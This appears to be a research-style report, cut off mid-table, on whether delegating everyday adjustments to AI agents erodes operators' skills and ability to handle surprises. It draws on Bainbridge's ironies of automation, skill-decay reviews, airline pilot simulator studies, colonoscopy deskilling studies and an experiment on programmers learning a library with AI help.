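# How handing everyday adjustments to AI agents can weaken operators' ability to handle surprises

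## Everyday adjustment, surprise and Bainbridge's argument

An operator is a person responsible for keeping a system running, such as a pilot, a control-room worker, a clinician or an on-call engineer for an online service. Operators follow procedures, but they also make small adjustments all day that no procedure specifies. They reorder tasks when a delivery is late, silence an alarm they know is faulty, or restart a program in an unofficial sequence because the official one hangs. Safety researchers are interested in these adjustments partly because the same people have to deal with surprises, meaning events that procedures, training and automation do not cover.

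An old argument about automation holds that operators learn to handle surprises by handling ordinary trouble, so a machine that takes over the ordinary trouble also takes away their practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the argument its classic form in 1983, with chemical plants and aircraft in mind. It now also applies to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, because they can make some of the adjustments that earlier machines left to people.

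### Work as imagined and work as done

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, use the term work-as-imagined for the assumptions people hold about how a job should go, whether or not they are written down, as in a procedure. Work-as-done is what somebody actually does, on one occasion or by habit. They argue that the two always differ because nobody can fully foresee the conditions of the work, and those conditions keep changing.

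Their most concrete example comes from a 1996 study by Cook and Woods of anaesthetic teams who had received new monitoring equipment for patients on cardiopulmonary bypass, where a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. The teams had to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, which they could do only after a long set-up routine. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the pressure sensors, chose which channels would appear in a fixed-scale window and brought that window up on the screen. The staff developed this routine themselves and came to call the result the "normal" screen.

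The gap between written procedures and actual work is wide in health care generally. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) notes that some publicly funded health systems technically have more than 2,000 policies in force, and that a single guideline for a common complaint such as asthma can run past fifty pages. Staff who read and applied all of it for every patient would have almost no time left for treatment. Better drafting would not close the gap, because a hospital changes faster than anyone can finish describing it.

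Resilience engineering, the study of how systems cope with the unexpected, starts from these everyday adjustments. Human factors, the older engineering field that fits people and machines to each other, has tended to treat human variability as a defect. Paul Fitts, one of its founders, stressed in 1951 how fallible people are compared with machines, and the field's remedies have been training, procedures, better design and, where possible, automation. Hollnagel and Dekker reply that these remedies work only because people vary what they do, and so they call variability an "indispensable asset". The operating-room monitor, for example, was useful because technicians reconfigured it before every operation.

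Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss a harder case, the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing, and implicitly many airlines, held that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no extra training, and nobody told the pilots about software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The crews had no script for what followed, and their ability to improvise did not save them. Hollnagel and Dekker think the pilots had lost the chance to stretch their abilities beforehand. If so, people have to build up the ability to adapt before they need it, and they may not have enough.

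Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite say that the same kind of adjustment lies behind both failures and successes, so variability does not guarantee good results. *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) identifies a new problem of this sort in cloud computing, where cheap resources tempt developers to bypass company procedures and the resulting systems can be less dependable. Hollnagel and colleagues expect the need for adjustment to be small in aviation, mining and manufacturing, where engineers can specify the work well and managers can often postpone it, and large in health care, where this is often not possible.

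Hollnagel contrasts his approach with "Safety-I", his name for managing safety by finding and fixing whatever goes wrong. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects in *Safety III* (2020) that Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She may well be right about the profession's history, but her objection does not refute the narrower claim that competent people depart from procedures because the procedures do not fit the day's conditions. The operating-room study is decent evidence for that claim.

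### What people draw on when the usual way fails

Adaptive capacity is the ability to change how one works when a surprise makes the usual way fail. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who used to handle incidents at Netflix, gives a small example in a podcast interview, Oddly Influenced's *Resilience engineering with Lorin Hochstein*. Corrupted data in a feed meant the company had to redeploy a very large number of its services. Its tools could redeploy only one service at a time, so engineers gathered in a room, listed every affected service in a shared spreadsheet, and divided up the job of contacting the owners.

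A team needs expertise, slack and practised judgment to think of even a seemingly trivial response like the spreadsheet and carry it out. Expertise here means knowing how the system works and which parts depend on which. Slack is time, people and other resources that are not already committed and can be moved to the problem, such as Netflix's emergency room and the responders it could call in. Practised judgment is the ability, kept up by use, to notice that a situation is unusual and choose a response.

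Experienced people can also fail at this kind of judgment. Hochstein describes another Netflix incident in which a networking measure rose and some responders became so convinced the network was at fault that there was a loud argument about calling in the cloud provider. The network was fine. Netflix normally records a detailed trace of 0.1% of requests, but a bug had raised that share to about 100%. The extra work took up processor time across every service and left too little for the networking software. Each responder knew what the rising measure usually meant, but it was hard to see that this case was different.

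David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, has tried to turn such observations into a general theory called graceful extensibility, published in 2018. A system is brittle if it collapses suddenly when events push it past the conditions it can handle. A system with graceful extensibility can instead stretch at its limit and do somewhat more than anyone designed it to do. Woods assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops, so every system has limits and some event will eventually test them. He describes three ways a system can break down at its limits. It can exhaust its means of compensating, as when a service that adds servers under rising load reaches its maximum and then fails. Its parts can work at cross-purposes, each doing what makes sense locally. Or its people can keep acting on an outdated understanding of the situation, as the Netflix responders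 did with their network. According to Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a blog post on software operations, when a failure is completely novel, the operators have to work out on the fly what to change, and the system recovers because they change it. Woods also holds that tuning a system for efficiency reduces its ability to stretch. The theory is qualitative, and it gives no way to calculate how much of that ability a team loses when it stops doing a given share of its work.

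### Bainbridge's argument, step by step

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial processes that a computer controls and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

Bainbridge argues that a designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove him from the system. But a designer can automate only what he knows how to specify, so the operator keeps "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. The operator usually still has to check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, either take over or call someone more experienced.

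An operator who takes over from automation needs skills he has stopped using. Bainbridge gives the example of moving a process from one level to another. An experienced operator does this smoothly with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has spent his shifts watching a computer may now control the process like a beginner. He will also find it hard to tell whether a bad reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. Because he takes over when something is already wrong, he needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Bainbridge cites studies for the difference between novices and experts, but simply states that unused physical skills deteriorate, without measuring how far or how fast.

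Operators' knowledge of the system also declines. They can devise a strategy for an unusual situation only if they adequately understand how the process behaves, and Bainbridge gives two reasons why people who only monitor it will lack that understanding. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only when they use it often. They also develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether their actions worked, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Operators also need short-term knowledge of the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge, but someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time.

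The first people to monitor an automated plant are mostly those who used to run it by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on their skills". Later operators, who never ran the plant manually, could not be expected to have those skills. An organisation that judges its automation by the first few years therefore sees it at its best, while experienced operators are still monitoring it. The incident record may not change until they retire.

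Bainbridge thought monitoring an automated system was close to impossible for a human operator. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making them write a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, a company installs the computer because it decides better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. That person cannot do this in real time and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

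After suggesting remedies such as regular hands-on control and simulator practice, Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people. Almost thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues revisited her ironies using case studies from three fields that depend heavily on technology. They found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Because they worked from published cases, they could not say how common the problems were.

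The reasoning in most of this argument is hard to fault, but it assumes that ordinary work teaches people what unusual situations require, and that assumption needs evidence. Bainbridge relied on it when she remarked that if alarms in an automated plant are frequent throughout the day, operators get a lot of experience controlling and thinking about the process as part of their normal work.

### What agents change

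An AI agent can take over handling the alarms. In the plants that Bainbridge described, the computer ran the regular part of the process and people dealt with the disturbances. Much of the automation built since then divides the work the same way. A cloud service automatically adds servers as load rises, up to a maximum that an engineer chose in advance, and beyond that a person has to work out what to do. Hollnagel and Dekker formally describe this type of automation as a machine with a fixed set of inputs, outputs and internal states. An input from outside the set leaves the machine idle, sends it to a default state or makes it malfunction. People kept making the adjustments because nobody could list them in advance.

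An AI agent can make everyday adjustments, including the diagnosis that comes before them, so no operator has to. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counts a system for running online services as agentic if it meets at least two of four criteria: it has an explicit goal, keeps a persistent record of the investigation and its hypotheses, repeatedly chooses what to observe or which tool to use next, and decides whether to stop, escalate or act based on new evidence. An engineer troubleshooting by hand does much the same.

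Few agents in the published research can change a system themselves yet. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen were copilots, which advise a person who judges and acts, and six could investigate on their own but change nothing. The other two could alter a system's state within tight limits, but neither came with a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

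Operators may lose much of their expertise even if they hand over only diagnosis. Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *OpsAgent*, mention in passing that on-call engineers who trace incidents by hand reason step by step and accumulate expertise, but they argue that manual diagnosis cannot cope with the volume. Their system, which they have deployed in production at the computer maker Lenovo, diagnoses incidents but does not repair them. It divides the reasoning among several agents. One works out when the trouble began, one classifies the type of failure and one looks for the faulty component, and they criticise each other's answers before the system issues a report. If the volume really is too great for people, a company that declines such an agent does not get careful manual diagnosis instead, which makes the technology harder to turn down.

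Other agents already make repairs. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) follows Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as it diagnosed and fixed a series of real database incidents at a large technology company. Limited access held it back more than poor reasoning did. Security layers such as private networks and read-only connections separated it from the live system, and it lacked some access in all five incidents whose cause depended on concurrent operations. Its wrong guesses were reasonable given its incomplete information. The paper covers only one agent at one company, but a company can change permissions much faster than a developer can improve a model's reasoning, so agents could move from advising to adjusting sooner than the 22 audited systems suggest.

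The claim that Bainbridge's argument applies to AI agents is a hypothesis. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that it does, though some of its evidence comes from tasks very unlike control-room work, such as writing essays with a language model, which one study linked to reduced brain connectivity. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the idea mathematically. In the model, AI depletes adaptive capacity when it replaces people's own search and diagnosis, and builds it when it prompts them to do more of both. The model shows that the idea is coherent, but only observation can show whether it is true. The hypothesis also combines several claims that need separate evidence: that experienced operators lose skills once agents do the adjusting, that newcomers never acquire them, that people lose track of how the system is behaving, that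 organisations fill the freed time with more work (as the so-called law of stretched systems predicts), and that agents hand back problems their operators can no longer solve.

### An on-call team with and without an agent

In an invented example, eight engineers share on-call duty for an online service and handle 400 abnormal events a year. About 380 of these are familiar, such as a full disk, an expired certificate or a server that needs restarting. The other 20 are unusual, and the engineers have to work out what is happening. The company then introduces an agent, which resolves 368 of the 380 familiar events and none of the unusual ones.

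| Per year | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Events that engineers handle | 400 | 32 |
| of which familiar | 380 | 12 |
| of which unusual | 20 | 20 |
| Unusual events as a share of the engineers' work | 5% | 62.5% |
| Events per engineer | 50 | 4 |
| Average gap between one engineer's events | about a week | about three months |

The agent clears 92% of all events, so it succeeds by the measure a manager would probably look at first. Each engineer still faces two or three unusual events a year, as before, but may now have gone months without working on any of the system's faults, and most of the events that reach the engineers are unusual.

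The figures are based on events falling evenly across the team and one engineer handling each, though a serious incident usually involves several people. They also have the agent failing at every unusual event, though a real agent would probably solve some. If it resolved ten of the 20, the team would face half as many surprises but also get half as much practice at them, so the problem would remain.

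The table also does not show that the team has become worse at anything. Many of the 368 events were probably repeats of the same few faults, and an engineer who has restarted a server thirty times learns little from doing it again. Hollnagel and Dekker discuss a more general form of this question as the substitution principle, the assumption that a designer can swap one part of a system for another without side effects. They point out that the assumption fails when the parts interact. If handling familiar events and handling unusual ones were separate jobs, the company could give one to an agent without affecting the engineers' ability at the other. On Bainbridge's account the two interact, because engineers handle the 20 unusual events using knowledge that the 380 familiar ones helped them build and keep.

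## How experienced operators lose skills they stop using

Bainbridge assumed that people lose skills they stop using, but she gave no measurements. Psychologists have measured this loss many times, in some cases long before she wrote, and they call it skill decay. In the usual experiment, researchers train people to a set standard on a task, keep them away from it for weeks or months, and then test them again.

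### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results on skill loss from 53 articles. It measured the loss as an effect size, d, which is roughly the average score after a period without practice minus the average score at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). Immediately after training, d was −0.01, or practically no loss. After more than a year without practice, it was −1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then did worse than about 92% of the group had done at the end of training.

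*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), a newer and much larger review, draws on 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports about skills that involve carrying out a procedure with some physical movement. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month when researchers scored accuracy and by 0.06 a month when they scored speed. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. Someone who returns to a task after half a year may therefore work at close to their old pace but make noticeably more mistakes, which can make it hard for a supervisor to judge whether that person is still competent.

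These rates probably overstate how fast an experienced operator declines. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the data that Arthur and colleagues analysed, and many laboratory tasks are artificial ones such as mazes or tracking a moving target. People retain natural tasks better, partly because they care about them and partly because the steps of a real job are connected. Earlier reviewers had also concluded that the most important influence on retention is overlearning, which means continuing to practise a task after learning to do it, and a control-room worker with fifteen years on the job has done a great deal of that. The extra repetition seems to tie the right response more firmly to the situation that calls for it, and to reduce the concentration needed to respond.

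The type of skill matters too. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained physical skills better than cognitive skills, a category that included perception, mental operations, problem solving and decision making. Researchers also distinguish closed-loop tasks, which follow a fixed sequence to a definite end, like a preflight check, from open-loop tasks, which have no definite end, like steering. People tend to forget closed-loop tasks faster. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a separate meta-analysis of workplace training, also linked greater decay to fixed sequences, heavier cognitive demands and longer periods without use.

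These categories do not clearly predict how well operators will retain diagnosis, the skill they need most in a surprise. Problem solving is cognitive, so it should fade fast, but Arthur and colleagues also list it as an open-loop task, which should make it last. The workplace review makes the prediction even less clear, since its complex tasks showed only modest decay. The reviews more firmly support the prediction that operators will lose memorised recovery sequences, such as the order in which to restart a set of dependent programs.

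These experiments also differ from surprises because, in nearly all of them, people do the task they trained on or something close to it. An operator facing a surprise has to combine pieces of knowledge in a way that no earlier task required, and knowing the decay rate of each piece is not enough to predict how well the operator will do this.

### Sixteen airline pilots without their automation

In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained professional pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, surprisingly well. They had lost much more of their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures, tracking which steps remain, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental calculations and recognising that something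 is abnormal.

Airline pilots today fly constantly, but automation does much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether this partial disuse has the same effect. They recruited 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, and put them in a full simulator for about five hours. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (an abandoned landing) into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. The researchers varied how much automation was on. A second pilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

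All 16 pilots had learned to fly by hand without electronic guidance, but only two said they still did so at least sometimes. None had recently practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

The pilots' hand-eye skills held up fairly well. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. During the arrival, pilots missed 4 of 48 speed assignments with the autopilot on and 7 of 48 with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) off, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pilots did worst in the intermediate condition, steering by hand while automation still gave guidance and set the engine power. In the missed approach, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in this condition, against 2 of 32 with the aids off. Casner and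 colleagues suspect that some pilots did not fully understand the automatic throttle when they used it without the autopilot. If so, the errors came from a partly automated setup that pilots rarely use, and had little to do with lost handling skill.

Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with cognitive tasks such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and noticing a failed instrument. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet.

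The test of failed instruments is the most relevant to surprises. The researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of failures, then gave the pilot a false heading, a false altitude and, in a third case, a blocked air-pressure system that made all the airspeed indicators show the same wrong speed. A pilot could catch the false heading or altitude by comparing instruments, but could catch the false airspeed only by noticing that it made no sense given everything else. Pilots train for instrument failures, so these were not entirely new to them, but noticing one without a warning takes the sort of judgment that a surprise requires.

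About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking. With the autopilot flying, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 6.9% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. The researchers conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, for example by checking its calculations as airline procedures require.

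This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation among 16 volunteers, and pilots who are weaker at navigation might pay less attention to it. The study also had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it shows only that they were worse at unpractised cognitive tasks than at unpractised manual ones. The inference that they had once been better at the cognitive tasks rests on their training and on the 1971 experiment.

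### Adjustment work is mostly cognitive

Most of the operators this report covers need little physical skill to make an adjustment. An on-call engineer fixes a fault by typing a few commands. The hard part is choosing them, which requires remembering how the parts of the system depend on each other, keeping track of what has been ruled out, and noticing when a reading doesn't fit. The evidence from pilots suggests that these mental skills are the ones that decline. Clinicians and plant operators rely more on manual skill, which they may keep for years, and this could lead people to overestimate how well they have kept their other skills.

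Mental rehearsal, or going through a task in one's head, reduces forgetting, and it works better for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. Arthur and colleagues left out studies that involved rehearsal because they counted it as practice. An engineer who reads an AI agent's report and works through the diagnosis before looking at the answer is rehearsing, unlike one who only glances at the word "resolved". The amount of practice an agent removes therefore depends partly on how people use its output, and the number of events it handles gives only an upper limit on the practice lost.

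In the invented on-call team, the agent cut each engineer's share from 50 events a year to 4, or one about every three months on average. If events arrive at random, then on any given day about three of the eight engineers will have gone at least three months without handling one, and about one will have gone at least six months. Before the agent arrived, even a three-month gap would almost never have happened. People in the studies pooled by Tatel and Ackerman had lost half their gains in accuracy after roughly six months.

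The loss is larger still for any particular fault. If the 380 familiar events come from 20 equally common faults, an engineer used to meet each fault two or three times a year. Now that 12 familiar events a year reach the team, an engineer would meet a given fault about once every 13 years.

These figures don't directly predict how much skill the engineers will lose. The engineers still build and change the system between incidents, which maintains much of their knowledge of it, and as experts they should lose skills more slowly than people in a laboratory. Diagnosing software is also not a motor skill. The calculation does show that an agent with a good success rate can take a team from constant practice to gaps long enough that researchers start to find substantial losses. How much worse the engineers will be at handling unusual events depends on how much they rely on the practice they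 have lost.

### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

The most direct evidence on experienced professionals and AI comes from medicine, though the AI is much simpler than an agent. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark suspected growths on the video, but the endoscopist still steers the camera, judges each mark and removes the growths. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

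Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on or off. The researchers used past records to compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had on average 27.6 years of experience.

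Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, with an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 would mean no change. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

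Other results in the same paper are less alarming. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The decline in detection was uneven. It fell by 15.1 points among the five female endoscopists and by 2.9 among the 14 men, and the men's drop is within the range of chance. The study included too few procedures per doctor to show much about individuals. Budzyń and colleagues also warn that the large falls at the two centres that started highest could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one.

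This was probably not skill decay from lack of use, or at least not mainly. The endoscopists kept doing unaided examinations, with 795 in the first period and 648 in the second, a drop of less than a fifth over about three months. The reviews of skill decay give no reason to expect experts to lose so much so quickly under those conditions. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to a decision aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That describes a change of habit or attention, which might come on quickly and might also go away quickly.

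### Objections to the Polish study, and later results

Other things changed at the four centres besides the AI. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Science Media Centre España's collection of expert reactions, Venet Osmani, who works on clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues that tiredness or shorter appointments could account for the lower rate. He also doubts that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months.

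Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The mix of reasons for referral shifted too, and more than a third of patients had no recorded reason. Adjustment can account for age and sex, but not for referral reasons that weren't recorded.

On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved before they had any AI, though the difference could be chance. Randomised trials have found that these tools raise detection by about 8 points, so the rate with AI should have been well above the old one if nothing else had changed. One explanation is that something about the second period, such as the workload or the patients, lowered detection on every day, with or without AI. In that case, deskilling did not cause all of the 6-point fall.

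Budzyń and colleagues instead think the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups were also using AI on other days and had become worse without it. A large American study is evidence against this as a general explanation. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that researchers compared 42 randomly selected Veterans Health Administration facilities that received AI devices with 97 control facilities, over more than 334,000 colonoscopies, and found significantly higher detection with the devices. Doctors at separate control facilities would not have been switching between working with and without AI the way the Polish doctors did.

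Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the original study's title, accept the fall but interpret it as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as the institution preserves the abilities that people need when the tool is absent or wrong. This is a reasonable point about where effort goes, but the study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

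Two other studies of unaided detection found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after the use of AI, across 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish paper. The six experienced doctors, each with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies, found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Three of the six got worse and three got better. The seven less experienced doctors did better with the tool, but after its removal their results were not significantly different from before.

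The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so the data are consistent with a fall of about five percentage points. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, where these tools help most. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked the tool and made little use of it. If so, those doctors can't show us much about the effects of depending on it.

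Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in design might reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegians had given it up altogether. The Polish effect could then be temporary and disappear once the tool is gone. This is a guess, since neither study followed the same doctors through both arrangements. Even if it is right, operators who work with an agent in a control room or on-call team could still be affected. Like the Polish doctors, they keep using the tool, and the agent passes them a problem now and then.

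The other null result comes from Japan. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half of the examination rooms at one centre and followed the doctors from 2021 to 2023, analysing 4,712 matched patients. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. In those rooms, doctors who started with a high detection rate improved, and those who started with a low rate stayed about the same. However, three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and that improvement could hide some loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial on the study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

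Henry and East (2026) noted in a letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, that doctors had found more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the tool draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that such large growths are hard to miss with or without AI, so the difference probably reflects which patients went to which room. The team added that studies of deskilling differ too much in period, population and method to allow a definite conclusion.

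The colonoscopy research makes a short-term drop in unaided performance credible in some settings, but does not establish how common or lasting it is. It is even weaker evidence about how operators handle surprises, because endoscopists look for adenomas in every examination, so the detection rate measures vigilance at a familiar task. The closest to an unusual case is the sessile serrated lesion, a growth that looks different from an ordinary adenoma and is harder to spot. The Polish researchers did not count these lesions in the detection rate. When Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raised the omission in a letter, the researchers agreed that the loss could be greater for such lesions, but nobody has yet tested this.

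### What surveys of feared skill loss can show

Many workers believe AI is already eroding their skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* cites a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees worldwide, reported by People Matters, 60% were concerned that AI was eroding skills. Three-quarters of those, or 45% of everyone surveyed, said it had already eroded some of their own, most often critical thinking.

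Surveys like these can show how widespread the concern is, which abilities people think they are losing, and perhaps whether they would welcome time to practise, but they can't measure skill. People who read about deskilling may start to see an ordinary lapse as a symptom, and the Polish study received a lot of press coverage. Respondents may also interpret a question about "critical thinking" in different ways.

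People could also make the opposite error and lose skills without realising it. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues raised this possibility in a 2024 paper, *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development without performers' awareness?* Budzyń and colleagues cite that paper as a reason to expect that automation can weaken cognitive skills.

The colonoscopy figures show how easily a person could miss such a loss. The 19 Polish doctors averaged about 34 unaided examinations each in the second period, so a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% means each found adenomas in about two fewer patients over three months. No doctor would notice that, and the patients whose adenomas were missed would not know either. It took a statistical comparison across four centres to detect the change. An operator whose agent handles nearly everything gets even less feedback,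 because as long as the agent succeeds, nothing reveals what the operator could still do alone. The staff of one accounting firm, for example, turned out to have forgotten several routine tasks only when they lost a system they had relied on for more than ten years.

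## Why newcomers may never learn to improvise

The accounting firm's staff had known how to do the tasks they forgot, but somebody who joined after the firm installed the system would never have learned them. Likewise, a newcomer whose AI agent handles routine problems from the first day may never develop the skills that experienced operators lose. The later operators Bainbridge described, who never ran the plant by hand, were in the same position.

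People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, so a refresher course can help a rusty expert much more than someone who never had the skill. A lost skill is also easier to detect than one that never developed. Researchers could compare the Polish endoscopists with their own earlier records, but newcomers have none. A manager can find out what newcomers lack only by comparing them with people who learned the job another way, and after enough years the company may no longer employ any.

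### How ordinary cases teach

A new on-call engineer learns mostly from problems that others already understand. An alarm goes off, she guesses at the cause, checks a log, finds that the guess was wrong and tries another. Within minutes she sees whether the service recovers, so she gets feedback on each guess. After a few dozen of these incidents, she knows how the system normally behaves and how often a plausible explanation turns out to be false. She also learns from small mistakes. If she restarts programs in the wrong order on a quiet afternoon, the company loses a few minutes and she discovers a dependency that may be missing from every diagram. By watching senior colleagues, she learns what they check first and when they stop and call for help.

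An agent can remove all of these chances to learn at once. It diagnoses the fault before the newcomer looks, makes and corrects its own mistakes where she doesn't see them, and takes away the occasions when a junior engineer would have watched a senior one work. She can still read the answer in the agent's report, but she has no guess of her own to compare it with.

Suppose a new engineer replaces one of the eight in the hypothetical on-call team. Without the agent, she would meet about 18 of the 20 familiar faults in her first year. With it, she would need more than twelve years to handle as many events as her predecessor handled in one. Experienced engineers mostly miss repeats of faults they already know, but the newcomer misses her first encounters, which would have taught her the most.

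She could study the agent's reports on the other 368 events and might learn a great deal from them. Researchers can test whether people learn when an AI supplies the answer.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran such a test on 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, one of them a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also ask a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. The quiz left out code writing because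 syntax errors are easy to fix with a search.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way the difference is large, about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group did worse at every level of experience, and the gap was widest on the debugging questions. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance, although four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second program and nobody with it did.

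Shen and Tamkin think errors explain much of the gap. In screen recordings, they counted a median of three errors per person without AI and one with it. Some errors were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio starts tasks and waits for them, which the quiz covered. A participant who fixed one of these errors alone had probably understood the concept behind it. This explanation is plausible but not directly tested, because the researchers randomised access to the AI and did not control how many errors people met.

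They also sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| What participants did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
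| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

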